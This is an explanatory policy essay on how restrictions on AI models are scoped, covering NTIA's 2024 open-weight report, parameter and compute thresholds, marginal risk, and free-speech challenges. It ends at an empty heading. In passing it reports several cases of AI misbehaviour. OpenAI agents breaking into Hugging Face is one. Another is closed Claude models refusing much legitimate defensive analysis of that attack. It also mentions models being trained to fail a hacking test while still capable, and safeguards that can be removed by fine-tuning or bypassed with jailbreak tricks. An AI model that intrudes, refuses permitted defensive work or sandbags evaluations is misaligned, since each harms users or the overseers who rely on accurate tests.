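# Narrow and broad restrictions on classes of AI models: how the choice of scope decides which risks are covered

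## What it means to restrict a class of AI models

A government that wants to limit what people do with AI models has to decide which models the limits cover. "AI" covers many kinds of software, from programs that play games to systems that write code or design proteins, and a single rule for all of them would make little sense. A law or order therefore applies to a class of models, defined by a *scoping rule*. This rule may be based on a model's size, the computing power used to train it, its score on a test, its purpose, or the company that built it.

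In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reported to the president on AI models that anyone can download. In the *Policy Approaches* chapter of that report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency wrote that targeted restrictions on certain classes of models may do less harm than broader ones. The harm is mainly lost research and transparency. The agency also warned that restrictions may fail to address some key risks if they use specific benchmarks or are carelessly scoped. Both claims are tentative, and the passage includes no measurements of either. As an example of the second, it notes that people make sexual abuse images of children (CSAM), and intimate images of adults without their consent (NCII), with downloadable models "well below the 10 billion parameter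 threshold" of the class the report was about.

### Weights, compute and benchmarks

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. These numbers are its *parameters*, or *weights* (the two words mean the same thing here), and training on huge quantities of examples sets their values. A model's size means its number of parameters.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it, so many developers keep the weights private and give the public access only through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and get answers. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an *open-weight model*. NTIA describes the consequences of such a release. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and money than building a model, and it is enough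 to remove the model's safeguards. The developer can no longer see what users do, and no one can take the release back. Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easy to confuse with FLOPS, a measure of speed in operations per second. The NTIA report switches between the two. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed in October, sets thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at the second threshold, running constantly at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a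 half days, to reach the threshold for models.

A *benchmark* is ordinarily a fixed set of test tasks used to score a model. NTIA used the word more loosely. The "benchmark" in its example is a parameter count, which requires no testing. In the chapter *Recommendations*, the agency's list of factors for what it called benchmarks and definitions starts with parameter count and computing resources, and includes performance on particular tasks only later. The warning therefore applies to every numerical cut-off, whether or not the number is a test score.

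### The class in NTIA's example

Executive Order 14110 defines the class, which it calls the *dual-use foundation model*. A model in this class must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Federal Register text gives three examples of that risk: a much lower barrier for non-experts seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated hacking; and the evasion of human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria belongs to the class even if it has safeguards against misuse.

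The threshold of "at least tens of billions" of parameters is imprecise. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's request for public comments, repeats the phrase. NTIA's July report mostly uses 10 billion, though one footnote has "tens-of-billions threshold". Because "tens" is plural, the phrase could also be read as at least 20 billion. A model with 13 billion parameters would be covered at 10 billion but not at 20 billion, which is a real problem for anyone who has to comply. The ambiguity doesn't affect the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA names in connection with abuse imagery, because its 860 million parameters put it below both thresholds.

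More importantly, a model has to meet all the conditions at once. Since one condition already covers danger, the condition about size can only remove models from the class, including dangerous ones. The size condition does save work, because anyone with the file can count parameters, while determining that a model is dangerous takes experts and judgement. NTIA recommended numerical measures for roughly this purpose, as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

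Even without the size condition, the order's definition might have left out image generators. Its examples of danger are weapons, hacking and loss of control, although they follow the words "such as", so a lawyer could argue the point either way. The definition also requires a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and a program that only makes pictures hardly is. The size condition is one reason the definition leaves these models out, but probably not the only one. Careless scope, the other half of NTIA's warning, describes the case at least as well as reliance on a benchmark does.

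### Act, class and duty

A restriction has three parts. It limits an *act*, such as training a model, publishing its weights, exporting it, offering it as a hosted service, or using it. It applies to a *class* of models. It also imposes a *duty*, which can range from reporting to a ministry to a complete ban, with licences, compulsory tests and staged release (widening access in steps as the developer learns what goes wrong) in between. NTIA listed possible restrictions that differ mostly in act and duty, including a ban on distributing weights widely, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on access through an API.

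"Narrow" can describe any of the three parts, and people who argue over narrow restrictions sometimes mean different ones. A ban on publishing the weights of any model, with companies still free to sell access over the internet, is narrow in the act but as broad as possible in the class. An order to withdraw one named model from everybody is the reverse. The interim reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It required companies only to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and did not restrict what they could publish.

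Most problems with a restriction come from how its class is defined. A lighter duty reduces the burden of covering the wrong models, but no duty applies to a dangerous model that the class leaves out. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett similarly separates what a regulation covers from whom it applies to, and where and when. He argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define the "what", but should start from the risk they want to reduce and then name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause it.

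### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

Any general rule will fit some cases badly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed", presumably meant to spare the guests a nuisance. The sign bars a well-behaved guide dog, which is no nuisance, but doesn't bar bears or pigs, which would be. Covering a case that does not pose the problem, such as the guide dog, is called *over-inclusion*, and failing to cover one that does, such as the bear, is called *under-inclusion*. The table compares the sign with an invented rule for AI models with more than 10 billion parameters.

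| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Correct. An unruly dog; a 100-billion-parameter model that can guide a novice to a weapon | Under-inclusion. A bear; an 860-million-parameter image model that people use for abuse imagery |
| Not dangerous | Over-inclusion. A guide dog; a 100-billion-parameter model that gives no dangerous help | Correct. A quiet human guest; a small spelling checker |

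The rule-maker can move the line, but that mostly exchanges one error for the other. Moving it to 800 million parameters would cover the image model, along with every harmless model between 800 million and 10 billion. Reducing both errors at once requires a test that tracks the danger more closely than size does. But lawmakers need more than a close fit to the danger. Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should be neither over-inclusive, which violates proportionality, nor under-inclusive, which makes the law ineffective. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. A parameter count is attractive because it is precise and practicable. It is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

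Covering too much is also easier to correct afterwards than covering too little. A waiter who lets the guide dog in only declines to apply the sign. If he turns away a customer with a pig, he extends the sign to something it does not mention. Schauer observes that this looks like a larger assertion of authority, especially in law, where an official needs some warrant for widening a rule. He adds that the contrast depends on how one weighs wrongful use of official power against wrongful failure to use it. For AI, this suggests that an agency could exempt a harmless large model fairly easily but would struggle to restrict a dangerous small one that the text left out. This is some reason to draft broadly and exempt later, though it has to be weighed against the burdens that a broad rule imposes in the meantime.

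### What NTIA recommended in 2024

NTIA considered three policies for open-weight dual-use foundation models. The government could restrict the availability of the weights, monitor the models continuously while building the capacity to respond, or accept openness and perhaps promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. The agency chose monitoring because there was too little evidence on *marginal risk* to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future.

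Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. NTIA counted a risk only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and from models outside the class, and greater for future releases than for weights already in circulation. Applied strictly, the comparison with models outside the class would exclude abuse imagery, because models too small for the class also produce it. NTIA still counted it as a marginal risk. Elsewhere, it acknowledged as a limitation that many highly capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit. The definition of the class therefore affected what the agency could study as well as what a government could restrict.

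Another problem with the standard of evidence is that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model should have stayed private may come after its release, when nobody can recall it. NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones, and measuring the delay, which it called the "policymaking runway". For each risk, the government would keep one or more warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. It would consider restricting access once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

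Monitoring of this kind only postpones the choice of a class, because someone still has to set the thresholds and decide which models to test before release. NTIA knew the thresholds would become outdated. It noted that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, although only the larger model met the order's size condition. It also saw that the class should perhaps grow to include small models if they keep getting stronger. But if training becomes so cheap that a very large group of people can do it, a broad rule may be impossible to enforce, and NTIA thought this could favour a narrower one.

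This was the position in mid-2024, when NTIA could still write that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than internet sources did. That judgement covers only the models available then. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and on 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The new order creates a class under a new name, the "covered frontier model". A classified benchmarking process is to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers who take part may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not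 authorise compulsory licensing.

The following month, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are narrowly tailored, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. Only the second condition concerns how the class is defined, and part of that gap would remain wherever the threshold was set. If a cyber test defines the class, a model that is dangerous because it can help design a pathogen, but is mediocre at hacking, falls outside it.

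## What restrictions cost, and when a narrower one costs less

Restricting a class of models hurts people who would have put those models to good use, so restricting a larger class should do more harm. NTIA listed the drawbacks of keeping weights private and noted that their size depends on the type and severity of the restriction.

### What people lose when weights stay private

Restricting the release of model weights reduces outside scrutiny. Someone who holds a model's weights can inspect its internal calculations and rerun the same version years later, while someone with only an API can only query the version the company currently serves, on the company's terms. Weights alone don't give a full view, though. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, told NTIA that the documentation released with open models varies widely in its detail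 and in the evaluation it permits.

Safety research suffers for the same reason, because researchers need a model's weights to study how they produce its behaviour. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, told NTIA that open weights let far more people than the few at industry labs study how to make models safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, gave an example from research in general, in which access to Mistral 7B's weights let researchers cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. (The same saving presumably helps people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards.) Some of this research can continue under a restriction, because developers can give vetted researchers access to private weights. But someone has to do the vetting, and a company that does it has little reason to approve its harshest critics.

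NTIA's chapter mentions lost competition only in a quoted comment from Databricks, which sells data and AI services. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how any firm with servers can offer a published model to customers, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. When only the developer has the weights, it is the only seller or chooses who else may sell.

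NTIA also expected investment and talent to move to more permissive countries. A startup whose product is a downloadable model would struggle to stay in a country that bans the download, but the agency gave no count of firms or researchers that had left because of such restrictions. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) draws an analogy to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. The analogy applies more to bans on foreign models than to limits on what American developers publish.

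Finally, if a restriction leads American developers to stop releasing weights, people will build on what others release, and the US government will lose its say over which weights circulate and with what safeguards. This shift is already under way without any restriction. In the year to February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American ones 36.5%. The institute also cites a 2025 US government test in which the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards from either country's models, so this difference matters mostly to people who run a model without modifying it.

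### Figures for the value of open models, and who supplies them

Companies with a stake in open models are the most vocal in making the economic case against restricting them. Microsoft posted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July whose signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that these would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, but they offer no figures. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

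Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the opposite interest because his company sells access to closed models, but he does not call for a ban either. SiliconANGLE quotes him as calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Both camps therefore value harmless open releases, but they disagree about who must show that a model is harmless and whether this must happen before its release.

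The best-known estimates of the money at stake come from two economists, Nagle and Yue. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, Nagle describes himself as a research scientist at MIT and advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software. He and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. MIT Sloan reports that the site handled about 1% of global spending on running models. It also reports that from May to September 2025, closed models took close to 80% of the tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure usage) and nearly 96% of the revenue.

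The economists estimate that customers would save $24.8 billion a year if they chose purely on price and performance, which would move many of them to open models. They extrapolated this figure from OpenRouter and an investment firm's estimate of the whole market, and ITPro gives the range as $20 billion to $48 billion. The figure is a poor measure of what a restriction would take away, because customers are not getting these savings now. A better measure is how much more users would pay to run models if open models disappeared, which is between $350 million and $1.23 billion according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. The first figure is more than ten times as large, so using it as the cost of a restriction would greatly overstate the loss.

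Still, the smaller figure is probably too low for 2026. It leaves out research, privacy and the ability to run a model offline. Use has also grown. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 Chinese labs, most of whose popular models are open, handled over 45% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Prices explain some of that. In July 2026 the CUNY AI Lab's *Running on Open Weights* compared flagship closed models at $12 to $30 per million output tokens with open ones at $0.87 to $4.40. The lab uses open models itself, but it took the prices from public lists.

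A price per token can mislead, because some models need more tokens for the same task. According to Gizmodo's *Open-Sourced AI Models May Be More Costly in the Long Run*, Nous Research, which signed the July letter, found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. At four times the tokens, a $4.40 model costs as much per task as a $17.60 one, which is well within the price range of closed models. At 1.5 times, the $0.87 model costs the equivalent of $1.31. Whether an open model saves money therefore depends on which models are compared.

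The evidence that open models are valuable in security work comes mostly from one incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked two closed Claude models to help analyse the attack. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. According to Brookings, the staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The incident is a good reason to want such models available to defenders, but it is weaker evidence against every restriction, because a closed developer could solve the same problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less.

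### Marginal risk and the net value of a restriction

Against these losses stands the harm that a restriction prevents. Because misusers can turn to substitutes, what counts is the marginal risk of a release, which is the difference between two forecasts:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not*

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a small chance of a very large disaster counts. A restriction can prevent at most the marginal risk, and less than that if some developers evade it. Its net value is then:

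*net value = harm prevented − benefits lost*

When substitutes are available, a restriction takes away fewer benefits, just as it prevents less harm. If users can switch to a model that is nearly as good, they lose only the difference between the two. It is inconsistent to argue that a ban would be futile because substitutes are widely available and also ruinous because users would have none.

The UK AI Security Institute, in a finding cited by the Manhattan Institute, puts the best open Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on hacking tasks. An American limit on releasing frontier weights might delay some misuse by about that long, which may be worthwhile if defenders use the time to patch software.

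The combined risk of several releases can also exceed the sum of their marginal risks. Suppose two companies plan to release equally dangerous models. Blocking only one would prevent almost no harm, because misusers would use the other, but blocking both would prevent all of it. An agency that judged each release separately, assuming the other would go ahead, would find almost no marginal risk in either and allow both. A restriction that covers both models therefore prevents more harm than the sum of the two separate estimates.

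Officials have weighed the benefits of open weights in general against their risks at least once. In January 2025 the US export-control agency exempted published weights from a new licensing rule because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The government began to withdraw the whole rule that May.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, developers plan to release 200 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Each release gives users 1 unit of benefit they couldn't get elsewhere. Each dangerous model also adds H units of expected harm. A restriction can prevent half of that harm, but the rest still happens through substitutes or evasion.

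A broad rule covers all 200 models, including the 5 dangerous ones. It prevents half of the harm H from each dangerous model and loses 200 units of benefit, for a net value of 2.5H − 200. A narrow rule covers 20 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones. It prevents half of the harm from each of those 3 and loses 20 units of benefit, for a net value of 1.5H − 20.

| Harm per dangerous model (H) | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Best choice |
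|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −175 | −5 | No rule |
| 50 | −75 | 55 | Narrow |
| 100 | 50 | 130 | Narrow |
| 180 | 250 | 250 | Tie |
| 300 | 550 | 430 | Broad |

The two rules are equally good when H is 180 because of the 180 models that only the broad rule covers. Restricting those models loses 180 units of value and prevents H units of harm from the 2 dangerous ones among them. If better substitutes reduced the preventable share of harm from a half to a quarter, the broad rule would be better only when H was above 360.

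But the example assumes that the same share of harm is preventable under both rules, which can make the narrow rule look better than it is. The two dangerous models it misses stay available, and they may be close substitutes for the three it catches. If only a fifth of the harm from those three is then preventable, the narrow rule nets 0.6H − 20, and the broad rule does better once H exceeds about 95. A narrow rule that misses all five dangerous models loses 20 units and prevents no harm, which is the clearest case of the careless scope NTIA warns about.

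So NTIA is right that targeted restrictions may sacrifice fewer benefits, at least in the simple case. Whether they are also the better policy depends on H, and people who disagree about AI risk differ over H by far more than a factor of two. Someone who thinks releasing a single model could contribute to a pandemic will put H in the thousands and accept a lot of over-inclusion.

### When a narrow rule isn't cheap

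The example assumed that identifying the 20 models to cover cost nothing. If officials instead have to test all 200 models to find them, at half a unit each, the narrow rule costs 120 units and is never the best choice. Having no rule is best when H is below 80, and the broad rule is best when H is above 80. A cheap first filter of the kind NTIA recommended would help, provided that it doesn't discard the dangerous models.

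Uncertainty about where a rule's boundary lies has a similar effect. If developers can't tell whether a rule covers their model, and the penalty for a mistake is heavy, they will avoid releasing anything close to the boundary. Suppose 60 harmless models go unreleased for this reason. The narrow rule now costs 80 units instead of 20, and the broad rule overtakes it at 120. How easily doubt deters a release depends on how much the developer gains from releasing. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated this gain from Hugging Face data, using a model in which owners choose how open to be and other developers choose what to build on. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost to the owners, so they chose openness mainly because of what they expected in the longer term. If that is correct, a vague rule could deter even releases it doesn't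 cover, because it makes the future look less certain.

Counting models also understates the value lost to a restriction when one of them is the foundation for many others. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, by the Manhattan Institute's count. Many of these may have few users, so the number doesn't measure the family's value. But if one of the 20 models in the example were such a foundation, worth 150 units instead of 1, the loss under the narrow rule would be 169 units, and H would have to exceed about 113, up from about 13, for the rule to be worth having. The choice between the two rules would not change, because both cover that model.

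### The legal cost of breadth

A court could also strike down a rule against publishing model weights. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts have not settled whether publishing weights counts as speech.

The argument that restricting AI models restricts speech goes back to the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion, but two other appeals courts also applied the First Amendment to code, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Electronic Frontier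 Foundation (EFF), which backed Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights differ from source code because nobody reads them. Even a skilled engineer can't tell what billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing them by computer. People share weights mainly so that machines can run the calculations. He allows for two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all. He considered the second minor because most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud, but it matters more now that open models have a larger share of use.

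Some defenders of open weights weaken their case for free-speech protection. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code (the machine-readable form of a program) does. But the *Corley* court held that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected. A better argument would be that researchers send weights to other researchers, who study them.

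Whether model output is speech is also disputed. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that it is, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what models may tell people. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their output isn't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. If Barthold is right, a rule could conflict with the First Amendment even though the weights are unprotected.

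The most important recent ruling came in Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law on files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. The law bars people from distributing these files, which the company publishes, to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence or registration. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the First Amendment covers code only where its use is expressive. To decide that, judges have to look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The company lost because its complaint did not supply those facts. It has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered even without them, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). The justices have ordered the state to respond, according to a late-September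 report, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

Under a test like the Third Circuit's, a company that publishes weights so that customers can run a product would probably have a weak claim, while a laboratory that publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding would have a better one. A restriction on a broad class covers both, so more people with better claims would have a reason to sue.

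Once a court decides that the First Amendment applies, it asks how well the rule fits its purpose. If a rule burdens speech only incidentally, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the burden may be no greater than necessary. Paradis (2024) argues for strict scrutiny, a much harder test to pass, when rules target language models. In the invented example, the narrow rule would be much easier to defend, because it keeps 17 harmless models private to stop 3 dangerous ones, while the broad rule keeps 195 private to stop 5.

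A precisely defined class also helps a law survive a vagueness challenge. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was too vague to follow, but the Third Circuit disagreed, partly because the law covers a narrow category of files and so gives fair notice of what it forbids. That part of the ruling does not depend on whether code is speech.

Not everyone expects these problems to be serious. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), written by legal scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, called the free-speech objection to the bill "quite weak". Narrow restrictions can also face free-speech objections. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users from two named models, *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter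 The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. That objection is to the requirement itself, so it would apply whether a licence covered one model or two hundred. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections from the start.

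## Limits set by model size or training compute

Size is one of the easiest properties of an AI model to regulate because the developer chooses the number of parameters before training starts. Training compute takes a little more work to determine. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Under the laws described below, developers calculate it themselves and report the result.

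### From parameters to compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 in the formula for training compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula applies to *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token.

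NTIA's example of a small Llama model that beat an older, larger one also shows how far parameter count and training compute can diverge. Meta trained the older model on about 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

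The newer model has about a ninth of the older model's parameters but was trained on seven and a half times as much text, so its training took only about 14% less compute. A limit of 10 billion parameters would cover only the older model, while a compute limit would nearly always cover both or neither. The general compute limits now in law cover neither, because even the lowest is about twelve times the compute used to train the older model.

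A parameter count can also be ambiguous. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them on any one token, so whether a limit of 20 billion covers it depends on which number the rule uses. Developers can also reduce the count by pruning a finished model, deleting parameters that contribute little. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that using only some parameters per token and pruning can both leave a model's capabilities unchanged. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* adds that the count may be an especially poor guide to performance across different kinds of model, such as text and image generators. Compute avoids some of these problems, and most recent laws use it instead.

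### The lines in law

Laws differ on which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act's recitals also include all other computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples that another model writes).

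Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the most extreme case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Counting it would also require every firm that adapts a model to recalculate the total. Those percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so counting only pre-training is now harder to defend.

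| Law | Line (FLOP) | Status | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
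| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents |

Illinois' SB 315 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. California and New York add a revenue test for their heaviest duties, and the revoked executive order had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

None of these laws bans developers from training a model or publishing its weights because of the amount of training compute. The US government came closest with its January 2025 export rule, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted published weights.

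The number of models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 operations. They knew of several others that probably exceeded that threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before.

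October 2026 is about halfway between those two dates. Steady growth would put roughly 85 models above the EU line of 10^25 today and 40 above the American line of 10^26, but the forecast growth accelerates, which implies lower numbers for now. A reasonable guess is several dozen models above the EU line and fewer than 40 above the American one. This guess rests on a forecast, and developers of closed models rarely publish their compute.

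### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Training with more compute has reliably produced models that make fewer prediction errors, and these models tend to be more capable. A more capable model is more useful to criminals, and its failures do more damage because more people rely on it.

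Another advantage of using training compute is that companies know roughly how much a model will need before training starts, because large runs are so expensive that companies plan them in detail. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, when a thief could already copy the weights. A test of the model's capabilities comes too late for that. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, make the same point about rules on training data, which a developer can't follow if it learns only after deployment that they applied.

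Compute limits are also harder to game than limits based on test scores. A company could get a low score on a hacking test by training its model to fail the test, even though the model is still good at hacking. If the company cuts its training compute and uses the same methods, it gets a worse model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

The last argument for a compute threshold is that, if set at 10^26 operations, it spares nearly all academics and small firms the burden of regulation without needing an exemption for them. Hardly any other test does this so simply. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing alone would cost about $70 million for a model at that level, and $7 million for one at 10^25, at what they called an optimistic rental price for chips.

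I find most of this convincing as far as it goes, but it is a defence of reporting and testing.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and say that it alone should generally not determine what a developer must do to make a model safe. They also want stricter requirements to have higher compute thresholds. A ban on publishing the weights of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations would go well beyond what their argument supports.

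Outside verification, a claimed advantage of compute limits, remains mostly a prospect. A cloud company could in principle confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread widely. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

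### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, wrote her critique in 2024 while leading the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it trains models that such rules might cover, but readers can check the argument without trusting the company.

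Hooker disputes two assumptions, that more compute means more ability and that more ability means more risk. Against the first, Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates with more than twenty times as many parameters. This example is a stronger challenge to compute thresholds than NTIA's pair because the weaker model also used more compute. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times the figure for the Llama model. A threshold of 10^24 operations would therefore have covered Falcon but not the more capable Llama model. Better data, better training methods and new designs can all allow a model to outperform one trained with more compute.

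Cohere disputes the second assumption, arguing that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. It also worries that compute thresholds would draw attention away from harms that smaller models already cause.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. In their account, compute predicts error, error predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, though each prediction is imperfect. If, for illustration, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and worked only through the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so three fairly good links can make a mediocre proxy. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the threshold is for. A mediocre proxy can still be good enough to decide which models to examine, especially when the examination can clear them. Under the EU AI Act, a developer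 whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

There is also no natural place to put the line. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a published formula for the prediction error, or *loss*, of a well-trained language model that took C operations:

*loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

The calculated loss is about 1.84 at 10^25 operations and 1.80 at 10^26. It falls smoothly as compute increases, with no break at either number. Particular abilities can appear more suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and accuracy jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. But such jumps come at different amounts of compute for different tasks, so they don't suggest a single threshold either.

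### How models gain ability without crossing the line

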